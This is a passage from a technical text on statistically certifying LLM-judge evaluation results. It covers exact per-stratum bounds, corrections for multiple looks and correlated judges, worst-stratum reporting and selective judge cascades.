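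The three strata have three limits each, so each of the nine limits gets an error probability of 0.05/9, or 0.56%. The judge passes 1,950 of the 2,500 long answers. In the calibration set, it passes 54 of the 60 good long answers and 5 of the 15 bad ones. The limits are p_low = 0.758, s_high = 0.973 and f_high = 0.684, so the bound is 0.074/0.289, or 0.26. For agent tasks, f_high is 0.98, well above the raw score, so the bound is 0. The next table compares these results with those from the human labels alone and from the normal-approximation interval of Lee and colleagues, at the same joint 95% level.

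| Stratum | Human labels alone, exact | Corrected score, normal approximation | Corrected score, exact limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Long answers | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Agent tasks | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The exact method is conservative because it assumes that p, s and f are all at their worst limits together. For the long answers, though, most of the reduction comes from f. Replacing only f with its upper limit lowers the corrected score from 0.79 to 0.44. The normal approximation assumes that an error in f has a linear effect, but J shrinks as f rises, so large errors have a disproportionate effect. Errors that large are possible with only 15 bad outputs.

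Dividing δ unevenly raises the bound a little. Verdicts are plentiful, so the limit for p stays tight even with a small share of the error probability. Giving about 70% of the stratum's error probability to f, 24% to s and 6% to p raises the bound for long answers to 0.31. The evaluator must choose the division before looking at the labels. More labels help more, but even with 400 good and 400 bad labelled outputs and the same observed error rates, the bound would be only about 0.67, compared with 0.68 from the 75 human labels alone.

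Like the corrected score itself, this bound is therefore mainly useful when the labels are not a fresh random sample from the stratum.

### Normal intervals with few labels

Dividing δ doesn't fix a bound that was already invalid. Suppose a stratum has a true accuracy of 0.95 and 75 human labels. The usual normal lower bound, 1.645 standard errors below the observed pass rate, should exceed the true accuracy in 5% of samples, but it does so in 10.6%, the ones with at most one failure. The Bonferroni multiplier of 2.13 should reduce the error rate to 1.7%, but the bound is still too high in exactly the same samples. When a sample has no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so a larger multiplier doesn't lower the bound.

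Bowyer and colleagues warn that evaluators often have small samples of this kind even in large benchmarks. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Results from different categories don't follow a common distribution, so the benchmark's overall size doesn't justify a normal approximation for each category. In their simulations with 3 to 100 questions, ordinary bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy too rarely. On a real test of tool use with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended beyond 0 or 1 and others had zero width.

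The exact bounds avoid these problems, so they remain the safer choice for a joint certificate.

### Strata chosen after seeing the labels

Every method so far assumes that the evaluator fixed the strata in advance. Suppose instead that the evaluator divides the outputs in 20 ways and looks for a group that does well. Each group has 30 labels and a true accuracy of 0.90. A group with no failures gets a 95% lower bound of 0.905, which is above its true accuracy. The chance of this is 4% in any one group, but 58% in at least one of 20 independent groups.

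In *Contract-Explicit Evaluation*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) flagged three of 44 training runs from one model family because their rankings were unstable when the scoring rule changed. The 90% upper bound for the share of unstable runs was therefore 0.146. All three runs had the same combination of training settings, so groups of 22 runs that excluded this combination had no flagged runs and an apparent bound of 0.099. After a Bonferroni correction for the six natural groups, that bound rose to 0.170, which is higher than the bound for all 44 runs.

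A correction of this kind works only if the evaluator can list every group that might have been chosen. Otherwise, the evaluator has to split the labels, using one part to find the strata and the other, not yet examined, to calculate the bounds. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that if the evaluator changes the design after learning even just whether a certificate passed or failed, the labels behind that certificate can't be reused to certify the new design. Pu and colleagues accordingly take a fresh certification sample each time they revise the grader's instructions. The same care applies to confidence thresholds for selective judges, which a later section covers.

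Splitting 15 agent tasks would leave only seven or eight for the bound. The evaluator can keep more tasks for the bound by defining strata with features that need no human labels, such as length, task type, route or the judge's score. The evaluator can study these features on all the outputs before looking at any labels.

Methods that form groups automatically have the same problem. Cer-Eval (2025) divides test items into groups and keeps adjusting the groups as results arrive, but its guarantee covers only fixed groups. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a synthetic test in which Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time.

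### Repeated looks and confidence sequences

Evaluators often check the interval as labels come in and stop when it looks decisive. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true accuracy. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of up to 3,000 episodes and recomputed a nominal 95% normal interval after each episode. The interval contained the true accuracy at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations.

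A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value, however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever they stop. In the same simulation, a confidence sequence contained the true accuracy throughout in 99.5% of the evaluations, but its intervals were wider on average at the final check.

The construction uses an e-process, which works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against a proposed value of θ. If the proposed value is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the capital has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. The evaluator rejects the value if the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. The confidence sequence consists of the values not yet rejected.

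For example, suppose an evaluator wants to reject every accuracy of 0.95 or below. One possible bet multiplies the capital by 1.05 for each pass and by 0.05 for each failure. At an accuracy of 0.95, the expected multiplier is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, so the bet is fair. The capital reaches 20 after 62 passes in a row. The exact bound with a fixed sample size needs only 59, but the bet lets the evaluator check the result after each label. A single failure takes 62 more passes to make up. A more cautious bet, with multipliers of 1.025 and 0.525, takes 122 passes in a row to reach 20 but only 27 to make up for a failure.

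Ameur and colleagues include the judge by betting on a signal for each episode:

W = m − θ + (R/φ)(Y − m)

Here m is a prediction of the human grade, made from the judge's verdict and other features, and φ is the known probability that a human grades the episode. R is 1 if a human grades it and 0 otherwise, and Y is the human grade. At the true θ, the signal averages zero even if the predictions are poor. The signal applies the correction used in PPI to one episode at a time. Because W has known bounds, the resulting interval is valid with any number of labels, unlike the usual PPI interval.

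To cover K strata or agents at once, the evaluator runs each confidence sequence at error level δ/K. The guarantee requires independently drawn tasks and a fixed agent, so a new version of the agent needs a new sequence.

*CELEUS* applies e-processes to a fixed pool of test items. It samples informative items more often and uses a small model to predict the results of items not yet evaluated. Correcting for each item's selection probability keeps the estimate unbiased. The method assigns half of its 5% error probability to the pool's score and half to the difference between the pool and the wider population. Allowing for that difference widens the confidence interval by about 0.006 on each side for a pool of 68,221 items, but would widen it by 0.066 on each side for a pool of 500, the number of agent tasks in the example.

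In the synthetic test that Cer-Eval failed, the e-process methods missed the true value in 2.1% to 3.0% of cases. On three benchmarks, *CELEUS* needed between 3,156 and 5,840 labels for an interval 0.05 wide, which is 54% to 62% fewer than a basic e-process method needed. But a single normal interval of that width needs at most about 1,540 labels if the sample size is fixed in advance, so an evaluator who can plan the sample size should do so. If the evaluator plans a few looks at the data, dividing δ among them is another simple option. With three strata and four looks, certifying failure rates below 5% takes at least 107 labels per stratum, compared with 80 for a single look.

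### Items that are not independent

Exact bounds also assume that the labelled items are independent, but agent tasks from the same code repository, or questions about the same passage, tend to succeed or fail together. If n items come in groups of g, and results within a group have correlation r, they carry about as much information as n/[1 + (g − 1)r] independent items. If the 75 labelled long answers came from 15 conversations with five answers each, and r were 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 34 independent answers.

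Ameur and colleagues simulated a comparison of eight equally good systems on 40 repositories with ten tasks each. When they treated the tasks as independent, their tests falsely detected a difference between at least one pair of systems in 18.8% of simulations. Holm's procedure with the repository as the unit of analysis reduced this rate to 3.5%. A bootstrap of the largest error that also accounted for the grouping of tasks by repository kept the rate to about 2%.

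These corrections need a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small simulated datasets, even standard errors adjusted for grouping gave intervals that contained the true accuracy too rarely. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at all the sizes they tested. If the groups are equal in size and sampled independently, the evaluator can get an exact certificate by picking one item at random from each group and applying the Clopper-Pearson bound to those items. The other items go unused, so human graders don't need to label them.

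### Correlated judges

Dependence between judges can cause the same problem. Lu and colleagues examined verdicts by 17 LLM judges on 49,667 comparisons of chatbot answers. They called a comparison contested if no more than 60% of the judges agreed on the winner, and 12.25% of comparisons were contested. The 90% upper bound on this share was 12.4%, close to the estimate because there were so many comparisons.

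The researchers then repeatedly split the judges into two groups of eight, calculated the bound from one group, and checked it against the contested share in the other. The nominal 90% bound held in only 55% of 1,000 bootstrap replicates. A bound with no margin would hold about half the time, so the calculated margin gave almost no protection. The margin accounted for the choice of comparisons but not the choice of judges. When the researchers resampled the judges as well, the upper bound rose to 0.143. Resampling the comparisons in blocks left it at 0.124. For a claim about other judges, the relevant sample size is 17 judges, however many comparisons they grade.

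Even 17 may overstate the number of independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judges from seven model families made the same mistakes, and found that the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges' scores. Under the paper's formula, these correlations limit a panel of any size to between 1.4 and 2 effective judges. Some of that correlation must reflect real differences in quality between the outputs, so shared errors are a better measure of the judges' dependence. In *JudgeSense*, 25 judge models come from only eight vendors, and the paper attributes a since-retracted claim in an earlier version to that version's reliance on three judges from one vendor.

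## How the weakest stratum limits the overall score

Agent tasks make up only 5% of the assistant's outputs, so their failures barely change the overall score. But these tasks can still cause most of the score's uncertainty, and they determine how accurate it remains if users start asking for different things.

### What an overall bound implies for one stratum

The overall failure rate is the weighted sum of the strata's failure rates. None of these can be negative, so w_k(1 − θ_k) is at most 1 − θ. An evaluator who has shown that θ is at least L therefore also knows that

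θ_k ≥ 1 − (1 − L)/w_k

For a stratum with a weight of 0.05, the right-hand side is above 0 only if L is above 0.95.

Suppose the stratified PPI++ estimate for the example equals the true accuracy of 0.89. Its standard error is 0.014, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.867. For each stratum, the table compares what this bound implies with the joint bound calculated in the previous section from that stratum's human labels.

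| Stratum | True accuracy | Implied by the overall bound | Joint bound from own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Long answers | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Agent tasks | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

A more precise overall score would not show how well agent tasks perform. An overall accuracy of exactly 0.89 could mean that every agent task fails and the other outputs pass 93.7% of the time, or that every agent task succeeds and the others pass 88.4% of the time.

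*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound for the tool calls of AI agents. A tool call has several fields, such as the recipient and the body of an email, and each field has a role. An automatic check decides which fields to let through. If wrong fields that get through make up at most a share α of all fields, they can make up as much as α/p_r of the fields in a role that accounts for a share p_r of all fields. No better bound is possible, because all the errors could fall in that one role.

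Fields that determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or a payment account, made up about 12% of the fields in the researchers' data. An overall error limit of 1% therefore permits an error rate of about 8% in these target fields if all the errors fall there. When the researchers set the overall limit at 10%, the measured error rate in target fields was 10.5% with GPT-4o and lower with the other five models. That limit permitted a rate of about 83%, so this calculation gives the highest error rate an overall certificate allows but is a poor predictor of the actual rate.

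### Why a stricter overall limit is a poor substitute

Rahman and colleagues also prove that a procedure can't protect a rare role if it uses only the overall error rate. They construct two situations in which the check receives the same scores and the same number of errors per call, so it behaves identically in both. All the errors are in the rare role in the first situation and in ordinary content in the second. In the first, the error rate in the rare role is the overall rate divided by p_r. To keep that rate below α, the check has to keep the overall rate below α × p_r in both situations, even though the rare role has no errors in the second.

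By the same argument, an evaluator in the example who wants a failure rate of at most 30% on agent tasks, but looks only at the overall score, must require an overall failure rate of at most 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. The assistant would exceed this limit even if it never failed an agent task, because its failures on short and long answers alone make up 8.5% of all outputs.

Weighting errors by risk and by the rarity of the role did not solve the problem either. Rahman and colleagues tried four ways of choosing a single threshold for all roles, including this weighting, and each broke a 1% limit on target fields for at least one of the six models. The highest rate was 21.2%. Separate thresholds for each role kept the rate at or below 0.3% for every model, but they blocked so many correct fields that the agents completed only 9% to 15% of their tasks, compared with up to 43% under a single threshold.

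### How much uncertainty each stratum adds

A stratum with weight w_k adds w_k² V_k to the variance of the overall score, where V_k is the variance of the stratum's estimate. Squaring a weight of 0.05 gives 0.0025, so a small stratum adds much to the overall variance only if its estimate is very imprecise. In the example, the contribution from agent tasks depends on how the evaluator estimates their accuracy. The table shows each stratum's share of the overall variance, with 10,000 judge verdicts and 300 human labels divided among the strata in proportion to their weights.

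| | Human labels alone | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 39% | 34% | 10% |
| Long answers | 47% | 46% | 16% |
| Agent tasks | 15% | 20% | 75% |
| Standard error of the overall score | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.042 |

With human labels alone, agent tasks make up 5% of the outputs but contribute more than 5% of the overall variance, because their results vary the most. The variance of a single pass-or-fail grade is 0.25, the maximum, at an accuracy of 0.50 and 0.0475 at an accuracy of 0.95. But long answers contribute three times as much to the overall variance as agent tasks do, so an evaluator who cared only about the overall score would have little reason to worry about agent tasks.

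The Rogan-Gladen formula changes this because it divides by J², which is only 0.0225 for agent tasks. Agent tasks then cause three quarters of the variance, though they are only one in twenty outputs. Using human labels alone for agent tasks and keeping the correction for the other two strata would nearly halve the standard error, from 0.042 to 0.022.

Too few labels can have a similar effect. If the evaluator had only one human label for agent tasks, and as many as before for the rest, agent tasks would cause 72% of the variance even without a judge. A stratum's share of the variance also grows with its weight. When agent tasks make up a quarter of the outputs, as in the changed mix from the section on calibration, they cause 89% of the variance of the PPI++ estimate.

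These figures are variances, which give only approximate intervals. For an overall bound that holds at any sample size, Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values can stray from its expectation. In its one-sided form, the evaluator subtracts this margin from the weighted average of the strata's pass rates:

√[ ln(1/δ)/2 × Σ w_k²/n_k ]

Here n_k is the number of human labels in stratum k. In the example the weighted pass rate is 0.893 and the margin is 0.071, so the bound is 0.82. With a single label for agent tasks, the margin would grow to 0.092. The inequality is conservative because it assumes every grade varies as much as possible, even though short answers rarely fail.

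### When the evaluator has no information about a stratum

More verdicts from a judge with a J of 0 don't reduce the uncertainty about a stratum's true accuracy, because the judge's raw score is the same whatever that accuracy is. The same uncertainty arises if the evaluator has never measured the judge's error rates in the stratum and has no human labels from it.

Ameur and colleagues give the range of overall accuracies that remain possible. Let ρ be the total weight of the strata without information, and let ν be the weighted sum of the accuracies in the others. Then

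ν ≤ θ ≤ ν + ρ

The lower end of the range is the accuracy if everything in the unknown strata fails, and the upper end is the accuracy if everything there passes. When neither of the judge's error rates is available in those strata, or J is 0, every value in between is compatible with the data. In the paper's example, ν is 0.445 and ρ is 0.20, so the accuracy lies between 0.445 and 0.645. The true value is 0.525. Assuming that the judge's error rates on short trajectories also apply to the others gives 0.431, which is below the range.

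If the assistant's evaluator had no usable information on agent tasks, the overall accuracy would lie between 0.865 and 0.915. The overall score would lose little precision, but the accuracy on agent tasks could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If agent tasks grew to a quarter of the outputs, the overall range would widen to between 0.675 and 0.925.

The range does not allow for sampling error. A confidence statement needs a lower bound for ν and an upper bound for ν + ρ, each calculated from the strata with information. Choi and colleagues make a similar distinction for outputs that nobody has checked. Of the 10,300 outputs in the example, people have graded 300 and passed 268. Without assumptions about the other 10,000, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 2.6% to 99.7%. The 300 labels are informative about the rest only because the evaluator drew them at random from each stratum.

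For this reason, a random sample of human labels from the unknown stratum removes the problem even if the judge is useless there. The 15 labels for agent tasks are enough to produce an estimate, though an imprecise one.

When strata are very fine, most outputs can fall in strata with too few labels. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' trajectories into 48 cells by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. The cells that met this requirement held only 21% of the trajectories under evaluation with 600 calibration labels, and 80.5% with 4,800. Correcting each cell separately, with pooled error rates where labels were scarce, gave an average error of 0.188 with 600 labels and 0.077 with 4,800. Labelling a random 12% of the trajectories under evaluation gave an average error of about 0.02.

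### Partial knowledge of the judge

Between these extremes, an evaluator may know only upper limits on a judge's error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that without such limits, any true accuracy is consistent with any set of verdicts, however many models or prompts the evaluator uses. Assuming that the judges pass good outputs at least as often as bad ones does not help, because J could still be 0. A procedure that always returns an interval, and whose 95% guarantee needs no further assumption, must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

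If the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b, the accuracy satisfies

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

with each end cut off at 0 or 1. The upper limit holds because the judge passes at least a share a of the good outputs, so p is at least aθ. The lower limit comes from assuming that it passes every good output and as many bad ones as b allows. This lower limit is the same as the one in the previous section's joint bound with the sensitivity set to 1, so the evaluator doesn't need an upper limit on the sensitivity.

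For long answers, the raw score is 0.78 and the judge has a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.70, so the accuracy is between 0.69 and 0.87. For agent tasks, the raw score is 0.775 and the lower limits are 0.80 for sensitivity and 0.25 for specificity, so the accuracy is between 0.10 and 0.97. Even if these limits equaled the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, the range would only narrow to between 0.25 and 0.91.

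Chen and colleagues require these limits to come from outside the unlabelled data, for example from an earlier validation study. Evaluators can also use the limits to narrow the range of Ameur and colleagues. If accuracy on agent tasks is between 0.10 and 0.97, the range for overall accuracy narrows from 0.865–0.915 to 0.870–0.913. The change is small because the stratum's small weight already kept the range narrow.

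### Bounds for a different mix

An overall bound applies only to the stratum weights used to compute it. Under the changed mix, in which a quarter of the outputs are agent tasks, the true overall accuracy is 0.80, so the bound of 0.867 does not hold.

Joint bounds for the strata don't depend on the weights. If every θ_k is at least L_k, the accuracy under any weights is at least the average of the L_k with those weights, which is never below the smallest L_k. The evaluator can therefore use the same 300 labels to give a lower bound on accuracy for every possible mix. These bounds all hold together with 95% confidence, so the evaluator can choose the mix after seeing the results.

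| What the evaluator knows about the mix | Lower bound on overall accuracy | Lowest true accuracy it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights: 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| New weights: 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Agent tasks are at most 25% | 0.57 | 0.725 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last bound assumes the extreme case that users ask only for agent tasks. Capping the assumed share of agent tasks raises the bound considerably, and a cap is often easier to defend than an exact forecast. If the mix is known in advance, estimating the score directly for that mix gives a tighter bound. With the new weights, PPI++ gives an approximate lower bound of about 0.74 instead of 0.69.

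In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested how a change in the mix of question difficulty affects error rates. They let small language models decline science questions when they were unsure, and set a confidence threshold meant to keep errors on the answered questions below 10%. The calibration set contained equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 11% and 9% when the mix did not change. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it never exceeded 10% for either model.

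A third model, Gemma-3-4B, still exceeded the limit in 11% of trials with separate thresholds, because its confidence poorly predicted whether it was right. The researchers had defined difficulty by the same confidence score that the thresholds used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they defined difficulty by another model's confidence, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

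Neither separate thresholds nor the joint bounds protect against a change within a stratum. If users start asking for harder agent tasks, the bound for agent tasks may no longer hold.

### The lowest observed score

If an evaluator reports the lowest pass rate among the strata instead of computing bounds, that number will, on average, underestimate the weakest stratum's true accuracy. Each stratum's pass rate varies by chance around its true accuracy, so taking the minimum selects for unlucky samples as well as low accuracy. For example, if ten strata all have a true accuracy of 0.90 and 75 labels each, the lowest of the ten pass rates will be 0.84 on average.

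The bias is large when several strata are about equally good and small when one is clearly the worst. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured it on three classification benchmarks by resampling the test data. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples.

| Benchmark | Groups | Observed worst group stays the worst | Downward bias of the minimum |
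|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 8 identities mentioned | 47% of resamples | 0.0131 |
| MultiNLI (contradictions) | 10 genres | 91% | 0.0012 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 6 languages | 93% | 0.0006 |

In the running example, agent tasks are so far behind the other strata that the bias would be negligible. An evaluator who doesn't know the true accuracies can check whether this holds by resampling the data and counting how often the same stratum comes last.

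A joint lower bound stays valid despite this bias. If the bounds for all strata hold, the smallest is no higher than the bound for the truly worst stratum, which is no higher than that stratum's true accuracy. An unlucky sample in another stratum can only lower the smallest bound, which makes it less informative but not false.

An evaluator who claims only the smallest bound doesn't need the Bonferroni correction, for the same reason that the intersection-union test doesn't. The evaluator could use the separate 95% bounds and report 0.30 instead of 0.25. The other three bounds in the table of mixes still need the correction because they combine several strata. An upper bound on the worst stratum's accuracy also needs it, because the lowest of several upper bounds tends to come from an unlucky sample.

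The minimum can also be a poor measure of progress. Marchenko and Somov found a prompt that raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 percentage points. German's score fell slightly, by an amount within the range of chance, and became the new minimum, so the minimum rose by only 2.4 points. They recommend reporting both the change in the minimum and the gain for the group that started lowest.

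### Should a small stratum have a veto?

A worst-stratum standard can reject an assistant because of a kind of task that few people use it for. In the example, the assistant passes 91% of the outputs that are not agent tasks, but the bound for an unknown mix is only 0.25.

The weakest stratum can keep a system below the standard partly because it has too little evidence. Even if the assistant passed all 15 labelled agent tasks, its joint lower bound for that stratum would be only 0.76, so it could not meet a standard of 0.90 however good it was. Finer strata make this shortage worse. Marchenko and Somov divided the same MultiNLI test examples into random groups and counted how many of 22 prompts significantly improved the worst group's score. Seventeen did when the whole test set was one group, but none did with ten random groups, although the predictions were the same. The intervals widened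 roughly with the square root of the number of groups. An opponent of a system could therefore block it just by asking for more strata.

Averaging over the worst few groups is not a good solution. Marchenko and Somov found that the resulting scores were more stable, but largely because they ranked the prompts almost the same way the plain average did.

The rest of the weakest stratum's effect on the overall score comes from poor performance, and a stratum's small size is a weak reason to disregard that. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which discusses using language models to simulate survey respondents, encourages researchers to report worst-group performance alongside the average, because the worst-group figure covers the people most likely to suffer from an error.

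It applies most strongly when some failures do more harm than others. Per 1,000 outputs, the assistant produces about 35 failed short answers, 50 failed long answers and 25 failed agent tasks. If a failed agent task does ten times as much harm as a failed answer, agent tasks cause about three quarters of the total harm.

Which score should determine the result depends on the claim. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares averages over all items, averages that count every group equally, and worst-group scores, and concludes that "None is universally correct". For a forecast of how many outputs will fail next month, the weighted average is the right score, and the weakest stratum should not have a veto. For a promise that the assistant works on every kind of task it offers, or will keep working as its use changes, the weakest stratum has to count. *Consequential Behaviour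 and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* argues for reporting both the average and the worst-group score, which doesn't by itself give the worst group a veto.

### Merging small strata

An evaluator can avoid a very small stratum by merging it with another. Merging the agent tasks with the long answers gives a stratum with 68 passes out of 90 and a joint lower bound of about 0.65. The smallest bound across strata therefore rises from 0.25 to about 0.65, even though the assistant has not changed.

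The new bound gives no guarantee for agent tasks. They make up a sixth of the merged stratum, so by the dilution formula they could all fail without violating the bound. The bound also depends on the mix within the merged stratum, and would be false if agent tasks made up more than about half of it.

Fields that hold credentials, such as passwords, were too rare to certify separately, with at most 22 in each calibration set, so Rahman and colleagues had to merge them with target fields and commands. With n labelled fields, their basic method can't certify an error rate below 1/(n + 1), even if none of them has an error. For credentials alone, this minimum averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, which was above the 1% limit. Merging lowered it to below 0.5%.

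The credential fields had no observed errors, but the study's certificate covers only the merged group. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% for credentials alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 error-free fields. The study had about 91 across all six models, enough to certify a limit of about 3%.

Merging strata does less harm when the evaluator wants only the overall accuracy. Choi and colleagues grouped outputs by the model's stated confidence and merged neighbouring groups until each contained at least 25 outputs. If the evaluator samples at random within each merged group, the overall estimate is still unbiased, but it is somewhat less precise and the evaluator no longer has separate results for the original groups.

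### Stating a minimum size

Instead of merging small strata, the evaluator can announce in advance that strata with too few labels will get no certificate. With three strata and a standard of 0.90, each stratum needs at least 39 labels, and 39 is enough only if all of them are passes. There are only 15 agent tasks, so the evaluator would report that number and the pass rate, and state that the evidence can't support a certificate.

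The overall bound can still be useful when one stratum is uncertified. The evaluator can count everything in that stratum as a failure, as in Ameur and colleagues' range. In the example, this lowers the overall bound built from the joint bounds only from 0.82 to 0.81. Leaving the stratum out of the average would hide its failures and change what the score measures.

Salem and colleagues require at least 30 calibration examples per group. Smaller groups use the threshold of a broader group that contains them, so the model can still answer some of their questions, but without a guarantee for the small group itself. Thirty examples are barely enough to establish the 10% error limit for one group, which takes 29 error-free answers at 95% confidence. When five groups share the 5% error probability, as in their main experiment, each needs 44 error-free answers.

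The full method, which combines these fallbacks with joint guarantees, reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the loss for Qwen came from how the method calibrates the broader groups, which receive only the questions that went unanswered in the narrower groups. Those questions tend to be harder.

### Setting limits by harm

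The evaluator can set a stricter limit on failures where they do more harm and a looser one where users can easily spot and correct them. A single limit for all strata is simpler, but it applies equally to clumsy sentences and wrong payments. With separate limits, a small stratum with harmless failures no longer keeps the system from passing, and a dangerous stratum must meet its strict limit even if it has little weight in the overall score.

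Strict limits on rare, harmful errors need many labels from strata that have few, and they can also make a system less useful. Rahman and colleagues' agents completed an estimated 25.2% of their tasks with separate limits for each role and a rule that restored suspicious fields to trusted values where possible. The agents completed 32.3% under a simpler rule without certificates for each role.

Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, because statistics can't settle that. The previous section's standard of 0.25 for agent tasks is so loose that an assistant can pass it while failing half of them. An evaluator who sets limits after seeing the results can always make them loose enough to pass, so the evaluator should publish the limits, with the reasons for each, before anyone grades the outputs.

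## Judges that accept, escalate or abstain

The methods so far use all of the judge's verdicts and correct the total. In selective judging, the evaluator accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the evaluator passes the item to a stronger judge or a person, or leaves it ungraded. The goal is to limit the disagreement rate, which is the share of accepted verdicts that differ from the human label.

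*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced the method that most later work starts from. Its judges compare two answers and predict which one most human annotators would prefer.

### Measuring confidence

A language model's own probability for its verdict is a poor guide to whether people will agree. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement by 0.217 on average. Jung and colleagues use "simulated annotators" instead:

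1. Show the judge five examples of one person's past choices, and get its probabilities for that person's choice on the new pair.
2. Repeat this with examples from four other people.
3. Average the five probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence.

When the simulated annotators disagree, the confidence falls towards 0.5. The average gap fell to 0.095 for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 0.374 to 0.075 for the small model Mistral 7B. Most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over several prompts with examples rather than from imitating real people, because GPT-4 Turbo's gap was still only 0.113 when coin flips replaced the choices in the examples.

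### Choosing the threshold

For any threshold, the evaluator can count the calibration items that the judge would accept and the disagreements among them, then compute the exact upper bound on the disagreement rate. Jung and colleagues start with the strictest threshold, work downwards, and stop at the first one whose bound exceeds the limit. The table shows this with invented numbers for 500 calibration items, a limit of 10% and δ = 0.05.

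| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 34 | 8.5% | 11.2% |

The evaluator stops at 0.70 and uses 0.80, which accepts about 60% of items.

Each test can use the full δ, as when strata are tested in a fixed order. With probability at least 95% over calibration samples, the true disagreement rate among items accepted at the chosen threshold is within the limit.

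This guarantee holds even if the disagreement rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls. A badly ordered confidence score only makes the evaluator stop early and accept less. Starting at too high a threshold has the same effect, because a threshold of 0.999, for example, may accept fewer than the 29 items needed to establish a 10% limit. The evaluator can choose a sensible starting threshold from the judge's confidence on unlabelled items.

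### Adding stronger judges

In a cascade, the cheapest judge grades every item and escalates those on which its confidence is too low. Jung and colleagues calibrate the first judge on all the labelled items, the second on those that the first did not accept, and so on. With three judges, each judge's guarantee has an error probability of δ/3. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if every judge's rate does. The limits hold for all judges at once, so the verdicts accepted from the weakest judge have their own guarantee.

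The researchers tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ = 0.10. They compared it with GPT-4 Turbo alone, set to the lowest threshold whose observed disagreement rate was within the limit, with no safety margin.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Cascade: accepted | Cascade: runs meeting target | No margin: accepted | No margin: runs meeting target |
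|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

The cascade accepted about as many verdicts and met the target far more often. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo supplied only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. But the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once when it used five simulated annotators. With only one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still accepted 60.9% of verdicts.

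The items that the cascade declined were also harder for people, with human annotators agreeing with the majority 81.5% of the time on these items and 90.2% on the accepted ones. Thresholds calibrated on some chatbots' answers met their targets in more than 90% of runs on answers from other chatbots. But that result comes from one dataset of older models, and the earlier examples of judges that treat two models very differently are a reason to check the thresholds again for each new model.

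### Removing position bias

A judge that favours whichever answer comes first can be confident and wrong. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents each pair to the judge in both orders and averages the two probabilities the judge gives the same answer. If the judge always gives the first answer a 95% probability, the average is 50%, the lowest possible confidence.

With Qwen2.5 14B on MT-Bench, a random correct verdict had higher confidence than a random wrong one 78% of the time, using two calls to the judge. Simulated annotators reached 60% with five calls. The comparison may be unfair to simulated annotators because the researchers counted votes, which gives only three levels of confidence with five voters, whereas Jung and colleagues average probabilities.

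*SCOPE* also uses a looser rule for the threshold. The evaluator takes the lowest confidence threshold at which the number of disagreements is at most α times the number of accepted items, minus one. With 100 accepted items and α set to 10%, this rule allows nine disagreements, while the exact 95% bound allows four.

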